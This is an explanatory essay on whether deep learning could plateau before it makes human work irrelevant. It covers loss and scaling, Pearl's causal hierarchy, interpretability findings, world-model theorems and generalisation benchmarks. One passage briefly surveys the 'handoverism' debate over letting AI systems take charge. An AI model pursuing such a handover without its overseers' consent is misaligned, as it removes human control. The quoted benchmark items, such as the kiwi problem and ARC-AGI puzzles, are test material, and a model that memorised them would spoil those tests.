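# Could deep learning plateau before it makes most human labour and judgement irrelevant?

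## What is deep learning, and what would count as a plateau?

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer program learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The program is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculations, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on data. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as do image generators and most speech recognition software.

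Researchers disagree about how far deep learning can go. Some regard it as statistical pattern-fitting that has advanced largely because of fast hardware, and they expect it to level off well before it can replace human work and judgement. Others expect its abilities to keep growing until little human work is needed. The two groups are often arguing about different things, because "plateau" has several meanings, and so does the claim that human labour will become irrelevant.

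The systems in dispute can do much more than the chatbots of 2023. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes. The evaluation group METR put the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about twelve hours, according to Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-open problems. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic, its developer, merged into its own systems, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

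### How developers build a model

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through its layers. In each layer it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The network then outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

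Training usually scores those probabilities with the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text is "The cat sat on the mat". If the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5 after the first five words, the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If it gives "mat" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.223. A probability of 1 would give a loss of 0, while a probability of 0.01 would give 4.6, so the loss is high when the model nearly rules out the right word. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this score over text that developers have kept out of the training data.

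Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, the computer calculates a slope, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with fresh text. For example, a toy model with a single weight *w* might give the right word a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), which is 0.5 when *w* = 0. The slope of the loss is then −(1 − *p*), which is −0.5 at the start. A step of size 1 moves *w* to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62, and three more steps bring *p* to 0.71, 0.76 and 0.80. A large model does the same thing with billions of weights at once. Cauchy devised gradient descent in 1847 with astronomical predictions in mind, according to *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory.

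Graphics chips suit this work because nearly all of it consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Each entry in the resulting grid is a sum of products that does not depend on the other entries, so a chip can compute thousands of them at the same time. Engineers designed graphics processors (GPUs) for a similar job, working out the colours of millions of pixels at once. Such a chip has thousands of small arithmetic units where an ordinary processor has a few fast and versatile ones, and it has quick memory to keep them supplied. Developers then link many chips together. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

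In pretraining, the first stage, gradient descent trains the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes the resulting model as a compressor. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, because the higher the probability the model gives a word, the fewer bits the word takes to store. A word given a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and a word given 0.8 takes about a third of a bit. According to Pachocki, most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and later techniques draw out its latent abilities.

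In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a person, or another model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant among the things that models learn at this stage, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). None of this learning affects pretraining loss, which describes the model before reinforcement learning begins.

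A trained model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, by writing out long intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This uses more computation, so each answer costs more, but the result is often better. OpenAI's Pachocki says that this drastically increases capabilities without reducing the loss at all.

### Four things that people call a plateau

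The narrowest claim is that pretraining loss stops falling. It must stop at some point because text can't be predicted perfectly. Even an ideal reader can only guess what comes after "my sister's name is". Nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects visible progress on loss to slow as models approach it, but he also expects each small gain near the floor to bring a larger leap in intelligence. The second expectation is an extrapolation, but if he is right, a flattening loss curve would be weak evidence that abilities will flatten too.

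Loss can also stay nearly flat for a long time and then fall. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published curve hardly changes between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then drops steeply. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that period, which may distort the comparison. Figures from different companies are even harder to compare, because each company usually measures loss on its own data.

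A second and more serious claim is that capabilities stop rising, so that new models can do nothing that older ones could not. But capabilities kept rising during the flat stretch in OpenAI's loss curve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, three OpenAI models whose losses all lie between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, they score 127, 142.5 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a rough minimum for what a model can do and is a poor guide to the maximum.

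Loss is still of some use as a guide to ability. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that accuracy on several popular benchmarks also follows a simple formula as the training budget grows, provided that the ratio of training tokens to weights stays fixed. So more pretraining tends to make models more able. But the OpenAI models show that if either loss or ability stops improving, we can't conclude that the other has stopped too.

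Capabilities might also keep rising, but more slowly. People often call this a plateau, though strictly it is a slowdown, and whether it has happened can depend on how progress is measured. If the length of task a model can complete rises from one hour to two, then three, then four in successive years, it grows by a steady hour a year, but its growth rate falls from 100% a year to 33%. Tests can also obscure progress. When a model scores 99%, its successor can gain at most one point, however much better it is, and a test with too few hard tasks can't measure the strongest models precisely. METR's twelve-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours, so Lee warns that an apparent change of pace may be a statistical artefact.

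Finally, economic effects might stall while capabilities keep rising. Most tests use self-contained tasks with checkable answers. Real jobs, as Lee observes, involve other people and shifting goals, and colleagues may not agree afterwards on whether the work was good. A model could improve on the tests for years while barely changing economic output or employment. However, evidence for this kind of stall is easy to misread. In December, Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue had stayed at about $50 billion a year since the end of September. OpenAI did not confirm the figure and replied that its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Even if the report is accurate, one company's revenue can stay flat because customers have moved to a rival or because prices have fallen. OpenAI and Anthropic had both launched cheaper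 models that September.

A plateau in loss matters to the dispute about human work only if it leads to another kind of plateau. The critics' forecast can be right only if capabilities, or at least their economic effects, level off and stay level.

### Limits of technique, of money and of choice

Progress can level off for different reasons. One is a technical limit, where no amount of extra chips, data or training would add much ability. Critics of deep learning usually predict this kind of plateau, but establishing it requires specifying which resource has stopped producing gains. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) points out that the industry has used "scaling" for one thing after another, from the number of weights and the amount of data to reinforcement learning and the length of the chain of thought. Evidence that one of these has stopped working therefore doesn't show that the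 others have.

When money or equipment is the limit, more computing power would still improve the models, but nobody can supply it yet. In autumn 2024 headlines declared scaling dead, and two releases in 2025 seemed to support them: GPT-4.5 disappointed, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Transformer pointed instead to a shortage of chips. A training run of 10^27 operations, the size that the earlier trend implied for GPT-5, would have needed at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 in all, many of them needed to serve users, so the run would have occupied around half of its chips for three months. Researchers had meanwhile found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. The renewed fall in the loss of OpenAI's models during 2026 fits that explanation better than it fits a technical limit. Money could still become the limit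 later. According to Infobae, four of OpenAI's computing contracts total about $710 billion, payable over several years, which is 14 times the company's annual revenue.

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and added that progress would still seem fast. In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable but proposed legal speed limits. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, his company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said that no security incident caused the delay.

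Outsiders may struggle to tell a deliberate slowdown from an unwelcome one. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. But the author believes the company did move something, because it disclosed the delay in a stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The disclosure is evidence that there was a delay, but it doesn't show how fast the company could have gone otherwise.

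### When would human labour or judgement be irrelevant?

The other half of the question also combines several claims. One is that AI is able to do most of the tasks people are now paid to do. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) similarly, as AI capable of replacing most workers, or at least most remote workers. Restricting the definition to remote workers is a large qualification, because it leaves out nurses, plumbers and everyone else who has to be physically present to work.

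AI could be able to do most paid tasks while people remained the cheaper way to get many of them done. Suppose an AI system can prepare a small firm's accounts as well as an accountant who charges $400, but uses $500 of computing to do it. The firm would keep the accountant. If the computing bill drops to $20, the firm may well switch, even though the system is no more capable. But if the system leaves errors that take a professional three hours to find, the cost of checking may mean that the firm saves no money.

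Even if AI works at a low price, people may still be needed to make decisions. Anthropic's own work partly illustrates this. By the company's measure, Claude has led 26% of its AI research and development work since August 2026 and has taken part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Claude therefore contributes labour to most of this work without leading it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and running the training, from research, which includes deciding what experiments to run and which ideas to try next. An AI might do all the engineering for less than an engineer's wage and still choose experiments badly, in which case the firm would need fewer engineers but just as much human judgement.

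People are no longer needed to make decisions if those decisions would turn out at least as well without them. Whether people should then give up the authority to decide is a separate question. A country could keep human judges and ministers long after software made better decisions, because its citizens wanted someone they could hold to account. AI developers are already arguing about whether to hand over authority, and critics use the word "handoverism" for plans that let AI systems take charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, a survey of that argument, thezvi reports that the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak wants people to retain control, with AI systems helping to monitor other AI systems.

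Deep learning could plateau at any point along this path. If capabilities levelled off tomorrow, AI could still displace paid work for years as it got cheaper, while people kept making the decisions it handles badly.

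## Is deep learning only statistical pattern-fitting?

A statistician would recognise the training of a neural network as a kind of curve-fitting. Many critics infer from this that deep learning will level off below human thought. Different critics have supplied different parts of the argument, which runs as follows:

1. A deep network fits a function to its training data.
2. The data record which things occur together, such as which words follow which.
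3. So the network learns associations and nothing else.
4. Human-level thought needs more than associations. People work out what their actions would cause, apply abstract rules to unfamiliar cases and know what words refer to.
5. No quantity of associations can supply these abilities.
6. So deep learning will stall short of human-level thought, however much data and computing power developers add.

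Premise 1 is true. Most objections are to premise 2, which may misdescribe the data, or to premise 3, which is an inference from how a network learns to what it has learned. Premise 5 also needs support. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, has given the most precise argument for it.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. For example, sales records alone can show that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Association is written as P(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* among the cases where *x* occurs.

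Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts. Pearl writes the probability of *y* after an intervention as P(*y* | do(*x*)), where do(*x*) means that someone sets *x*, overriding whatever normally determines it. A shop can't tell how doubling a price would affect sales just from past days when the price was high, because it may have raised the price on those days when demand was already strong.

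Counterfactuals are at the top and concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, we know the salary of Joe, who left college after two years, and we want to know what he would earn if he had finished.

Pearl's central claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that amounts to tossing two hidden coins for each patient in two hospitals. In the first, one coin determines whether the patient gets a drug and the other determines whether the patient recovers, so the drug does nothing. In the second, patients get the drug only if their coins match, and they recover if the first coin lands heads. The drug would also cure patients whose coins land tails and then heads,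 but they never receive it because their coins don't match.

Two hospitals could have identical records. In each, a quarter of patients take a drug and recover, a quarter take it and don't recover, a quarter recover without it, and a quarter neither take it nor recover. Yet giving the drug to everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50% in the first hospital and raise it to 75% in the second. A network could predict these records perfectly and still have no way to tell which hospital they came from.

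Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost any system of causes, some other system would produce the same observational data but respond differently to an intervention. More observational data or computing power would not reveal which system is the real one, which is why the result matters to the debate about scaling.

Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients given a drug recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save the half who would have died without it and kill the half who would have recovered. The trial can't distinguish these cases, so it can't show whether a patient who took the drug and died would have survived without it.

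Researchers often draw causal conclusions from passively collected data, but they have to add assumptions about what causes what.

### A worked example: kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues compared ways of removing kidney stones in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy, and extracorporeal shockwave lithotripsy* (1986). They counted a treatment as successful if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Treatment A below is open surgery, and treatment B is a keyhole procedure.

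| | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Treatment B | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B has the higher success rate overall, but A has the higher rate for both small and large stones. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because doctors mostly kept A, open surgery, for difficult cases. Large stones made up 75% of A's cases and only 23% of B's.

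For a fair comparison, we can estimate how often each treatment would succeed if all 700 patients had it. Of those patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so the estimates are:

- Treatment A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83%
- Treatment B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 78%

The general formula is P(success | do(A)) = Σ P(success | A, size) × P(size), where Σ means adding over the stone sizes. The raw 78% for A comes from the same sum, but weighted by the mix of sizes among A's own patients.

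The adjustment is correct only if stone size affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the outcome, the treatment doesn't affect the recorded size, and nothing else influences both choice and outcome among patients with stones of the same size. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) gives the general rule, called the back-door criterion. The variable we adjust for must not be an effect of the treatment, and it must block every path between treatment and outcome in the causal diagram that has an arrow into the treatment.

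We can't tell from the numbers whether these conditions hold. Suppose the two columns stood for low and high blood pressure measured after treatment. Part of each treatment's effect might then work through blood pressure, and comparing only patients with the same blood pressure would hide that part. If nothing else distorted the comparison, the overall figures would be the right ones and B would be the better treatment, even though the table is the same.

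Even after accounting for stone size, the assumption could be false. *Confounding*, an essay on researcher Léon Bottou's website, suggests that the availability of an experienced surgeon could have affected both the choice of treatment and its success. Accounting for that might reverse the answer again. Randomly assigning patients to treatments would remove the problem, because the surgeon's availability could no longer influence the choice.

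A network that learned to predict success from the treatment alone would output 78% for A and 83% for B. Those are good predictions for the next patient as long as doctors keep choosing treatments the same way. They would mislead a hospital choosing one treatment for everyone. Lowering the loss further would not correct them, because the loss measures only how well the network predicts the existing records.

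Pearl concluded in 2018 that human-level AI needs data combined with a model of how the world produces them. In a later essay, *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021), he accepts that learning from raw experience alone may be how evolution worked. He objects that the process is too slow and that people need answers in terms of cause and effect. These objections are weaker than premise 5, because a slow process could still reach human-level thought.

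### Abstraction and meaning

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, makes a different objection in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). He argues that a deep network can't learn an abstraction from a definition and needs thousands of examples. A person who is told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 knows immediately whether she has one. This objection doesn't depend on causation, although one of the ten limitations Marcus lists is that networks confuse correlation with causation, according to *Deep learning - deeper flaws?*, a 2018 post on the blog Thinking Complete.

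An older example from Marcus's *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) shows how a network can miss a rule. Suppose a simple network learns to copy binary numbers but sees only even ones, which all end in 0. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal passing through it. The signal from the last digit is always 0, so the weights attached to that digit never change. Given 1111, the network is likely to output 1110. A person would see the rule "repeat the input" and apply it to any number. Marcus thinks doing so requires symbols that can stand for any value, and he favours hybrid systems that combine such symbols with neural networks.

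The copying example is sound, but the failure depends on the network's design. If the network used the same weights for every digit, it would learn from the other positions how to copy a 1. Today's language models reuse their weights across positions in a text. They can also learn a word from its definition. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) showed that GPT-3 could use invented words sensibly in new sentences after reading what they meant. This result alone doesn't establish how reliably a model applies abstract rules to new problems.

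Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) raise a third objection, about meaning, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They distinguish the form of language, such as letters on a page, from its meaning, which links the form to something outside language. People also use language with a purpose and with some idea of what their listener knows. A language model trained only on text has access only to form. In their view, it stitches together likely sequences of words, and readers supply the meaning because they are used to text whose writer meant something by it.

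Bender had made a related argument with Alexander Koller in 2020. They imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can chat convincingly about everyday matters, but when an islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give useful help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

A lack of meaning matters for human work only if it leads to worse results. If a program runs correctly, its buyer may not care whether the system that wrote it intended anything. The octopus story predicts practical failures in tasks that depend on things the text never describes. It applies less well to models that also train on images or learn from the results of their actions, so it is a stronger objection to training on text alone than to deep learning in general.

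### What researchers have found inside networks

Premise 3 assumes that a network trained to predict data learns only surface patterns. But a network may predict data best by representing whatever produces them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested this with the board game Othello. They trained a small language model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The model learned to predict legal moves. The researchers then built a probe, a small separate program that reads the numbers passing through the network, and used it to determine which pieces were on which squares.

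A probe alone can't show that the network uses this information. So the researchers changed the network's internal numbers to represent a board where a piece had changed colour, and its predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, see this as a sign that the network has something much like a causal model of the game.

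Researchers have worked out the whole calculation in a simpler case. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used 30% of the possible pairs of numbers to train a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network first memorised those pairs, but with further training it began to give correct answers for the others too.

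The network had learned to represent each number as an angle, so that adding two numbers meant adding two rotations, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. It stored the sines and cosines of the angles and combined them using identities such as cos(*u* + *v*) = cos *u* cos *v* − sin *u* sin *v*. To score a possible answer *c*, it calculated the cosine of an angle proportional to *a* + *b* − *c*, which is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. It added the results from several frequencies to make the correct answer stand out. Gradient descent found this method without anyone programming it.

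Large language models are much harder to analyse, but researchers have traced some of their calculations. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal representation of Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". So, at least in this case, the model was combining the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

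These studies refute the claim that fitting data can produce only surface associations, but they don't show that every accurate network contains an accurate model. Othello and remainders have a few exact rules, unlike the world a chatbot describes. Good predictions can also come from the wrong structure. Windows on Theory notes that Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy predicted the planets better than the first version of Copernicus's Sun-centred model did. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it nearly always gave valid directions. But the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads, and the network's accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours.

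### Learning about causes from text and from action

Another reply accepts Pearl's mathematics but rejects premise 2, because text contains much more than passive observations. People write up clinical trials, describe repairs that worked and explain why others failed. A network that reads the result of a randomised kidney-stone trial has a report of an intervention it did not perform. In 2018 Pearl gave "What if we ban cigarettes?" as an example of a question no learning machine could answer. A chatbot today can answer it at length, using what people have written about smoking bans and tobacco taxes.

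However, text covers only what people have tried or thought about, and some of what they write is wrong. When a model answers a causal question correctly, it may be repeating an explanation from its training data. Richens and Everitt note that large models achieve top scores on causal reasoning tests, but that researchers dispute whether the models really reason about causes. A question about an intervention that nobody has described is a better test, because the model has to combine information about the causes involved, and reports of other interventions may not determine the answer.

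AI agents can also gather causal evidence. A coding agent that changes one line of a program, runs the tests and sees an error disappear has performed an intervention. Pearl himself says that AI planners learn about interventions by taking the actions available to them, and Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the intervention level. This matters more than it did in 2018 because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as by next-token prediction.

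Experiments on software are quick and cheap, and the agent can usually undo them. But an agent can't double interest rates to see what happens, and a drug trial may take years no matter who designs it. Acting also doesn't settle every question about what would have happened otherwise, as the drug trial with two possible explanations showed. So being able to act removes the barrier between association and intervention only where experiments are possible.

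### What robust behaviour requires

Richens and Everitt prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that keeps making good decisions when its surroundings change must have learned a causal model. This holds whatever the agent's design and however it was trained.

The proof uses the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on and wins one point for being right. It knows that someone will force the switch on with probability *q* and will otherwise force the lamp off. If *p* is the chance that the lamp lights when someone forces the switch on, the lamp is on with probability *q* × *p*, and the best policy is to bet "on" whenever this exceeds one half. If the agent changes its bet at *q* = 0.625, then *p* must be 0.5 ÷ 0.625, or 0.8. We can work out the effect of an intervention from the agent's choices alone. An agent that chose correctly at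 every value of *q* would therefore have to encode that effect somewhere in its behaviour.

With enough such mixtures of interventions, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct nearly every system of causes that affects the agent's score. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. When its regret (the gap between its expected score and the best possible) is small, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links.

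The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with a large set of changes, covering every variable in its environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the conditions that determine its score. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), this means there is no chain of consequences to reason through. Richens and Everitt expect that they could relax this assumption. More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that any existing network is robust enough to qualify. Richens and Everitt also say that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data don't contain enough information to identify one.

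The theorem supports part of Pearl's position, because it shows that robust behaviour requires causal knowledge. But an engineer doesn't have to put that knowledge in by hand, because if deep learning produces a sufficiently robust agent, the agent must already have acquired it.

A later result covers agents whose actions do change their surroundings. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The term has other uses, including for video generators and simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. They consider an agent that can pursue goals with up to *n* steps and succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If the true probability of a particular outcome is *P*, the agent's behaviour reveals an estimate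 of it with an error no larger than

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

For an outcome that happens half the time and an agent with *δ* = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.11 when *n* = 51 and 0.03 when *n* = 501. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. But the researchers also prove that an agent can be perfect at single-step goals without its behaviour revealing anything about these probabilities.

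The original proof assumes that the agent sees the complete state of a world with finitely many states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the world. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) requires good average performance rather than good performance on every goal, but its method can't generally identify causes that operate between different parts of the world at the same moment. All these theorems assume an agent that is already capable, so they don't show whether more training will produce one.

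### Does "only" carry the argument?

The argument uses "pattern-fitting" to mean both a method of training and what that training produces. Gradient descent favours any weights that reduce the loss, whether they memorise examples, rely on a coincidence or carry out the calculation that generated the data. The network that learned remainders first memorised examples and later did the calculation, though the data and training method stayed the same. So premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 1, because the training method alone doesn't determine what a system can compute.

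Predicting the limits of neural networks from their training method has failed before. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat used statistical theory to argue that general-purpose neural networks would be inadequate for difficult perception problems, and that engineers would have to build in the important properties by hand. An essay on Windows on Theory describes them as completely wrong in hindsight. It argues that the equations of deep learning match those of model-fitting, but that training a large model is more like teaching a student, because practice on varied material builds skills that transfer to other tasks.

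Pearl's result still holds, but the limit comes from the information available and applies to people as well as neural networks. A doctor who had only the kidney-stone table and didn't know how the figures came about couldn't choose the right treatment either. People get past this limit by experimenting, learning from others' experiments and making assumptions about causes, and AI systems can do all three. Where experiments are slow or forbidden, scarce causal evidence could hold back both AI and human researchers. This is a reason to expect slower progress in economics or medicine than in programming, but it doesn't establish premise 6.

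The replies don't establish how often training finds the underlying rule when a shortcut would score just as well. Both would give the same loss on familiar data, so the evidence has to come from problems where the shortcut would fail.

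## Can systems trained on patterns solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Suppose a program learns the squares of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 by plotting them and joining the points with straight lines. For the square of 4.5, it takes the value halfway between 16 and 25, 20.5, which is close to the correct answer of 20.25. For the square of 20, it extends its last line and gets 290 instead of 400. Statisticians call estimating between known cases interpolation, and estimating beyond them extrapolation. A program that had learned to multiply a number by itself would get both answers right.

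To judge whether a model can solve new kinds of problems, it is more useful to ask how much of a solution it could have taken from its training data than whether it is interpolating. A known problem with new names in it requires almost nothing new, while a problem that has defeated mathematicians for a century requires a great deal. Critics of deep learning often say that language models only interpolate, but it is hard to say what lies "between" known texts or images. In the strict geometric sense, interpolation means that a new case is a weighted average of old ones. If we describe every item by 100 yes-or-no features, no item is a weighted average of the others, so every new item counts as extrapolation, even if it differs from a familiar one in a single trivial way. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) found much the same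 with real images. This definition therefore can't tell us whether a model has learned a rule.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a problem is unlike those a system was trained on. Developers rarely publish their training data, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. The data may contain a test question in another language, or a forum discussion of the answer. Developers also create huge numbers of practice problems, some of which may closely resemble a well-known test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a puzzle competition, warns of new ways that tests can leak into training. In its written reasoning, one model matched numbers to colours using the competition's usual code, although its instructions had not mentioned colours.

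Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by altering familiar questions, keeping new ones private and, most recently, setting problems that nobody had solved.

### Altered sums and longer puzzles

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems from a popular test into templates, then generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Anyone who understood a problem would do about equally well on every version. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which suggests that they had partly memorised the originals. Some small models lost several points, but GPT-4o, one of the strongest at the time, lost less than one.

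Adding irrelevant details lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by up to 65 percentage points on problems of this kind, and even OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost 17.5.

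The researchers concluded that the models were copying steps from their training examples instead of reasoning. But the study didn't compare the models with people, who make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most combined the numbers to get an answer. The numbers in school problems nearly always matter, so pupils and models can pick up the habit of using all of them.

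Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles that get longer while their rules stay the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero by about ten discs. As they approached that point, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle didn't help.

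Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Claude as a co-author. He pointed out that the models had output limits. At ten tokens a move, the fifteen-disc solution would take about 330,000 tokens, and one model's limit was 64,000. The models could write a short program that printed all the moves. The study had also marked models wrong on river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three.

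These objections explain the failures in the hardest cases but not the others. The ten-disc solution would fit in about 10,000 tokens. One model made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet failed a solvable river crossing that takes only 11 moves. Apple's researchers suspected that it had seen few river crossings of that size in training. If so, the model relied more on familiarity with a puzzle than on its rules. Both studies found real weaknesses in the models of 2024 and early 2025, but neither could show that those weaknesses would persist.

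### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, proposed a different kind of test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practised. On this definition, a high score after a million similar exercises is weak evidence of intelligence. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI-1, consists of small puzzles made of coloured squares. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that changes the first grid in each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that a young child has, such as counting and symmetry.

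Chollet's foundation has since released two harder versions and keeps the puzzles for its official tests private. The latest scores below are the highest on the ARC Prize leaderboard in November 2026, all from OpenAI's GPT-6.2, except the 81.2%, which *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The December 2025 figure comes from ARC Prize (2025).

| Version | Task | People | Earlier model score | Latest score |
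|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of grids | 64% on average, on a public set | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combine several rules, or work out when each applies | About 60% on average | 37.6% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explore a game without instructions, find the goal and reach it in few moves | People solved every game | 0.37% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, March 2026) | 100% with saved reasoning, 81.2% with notes only |

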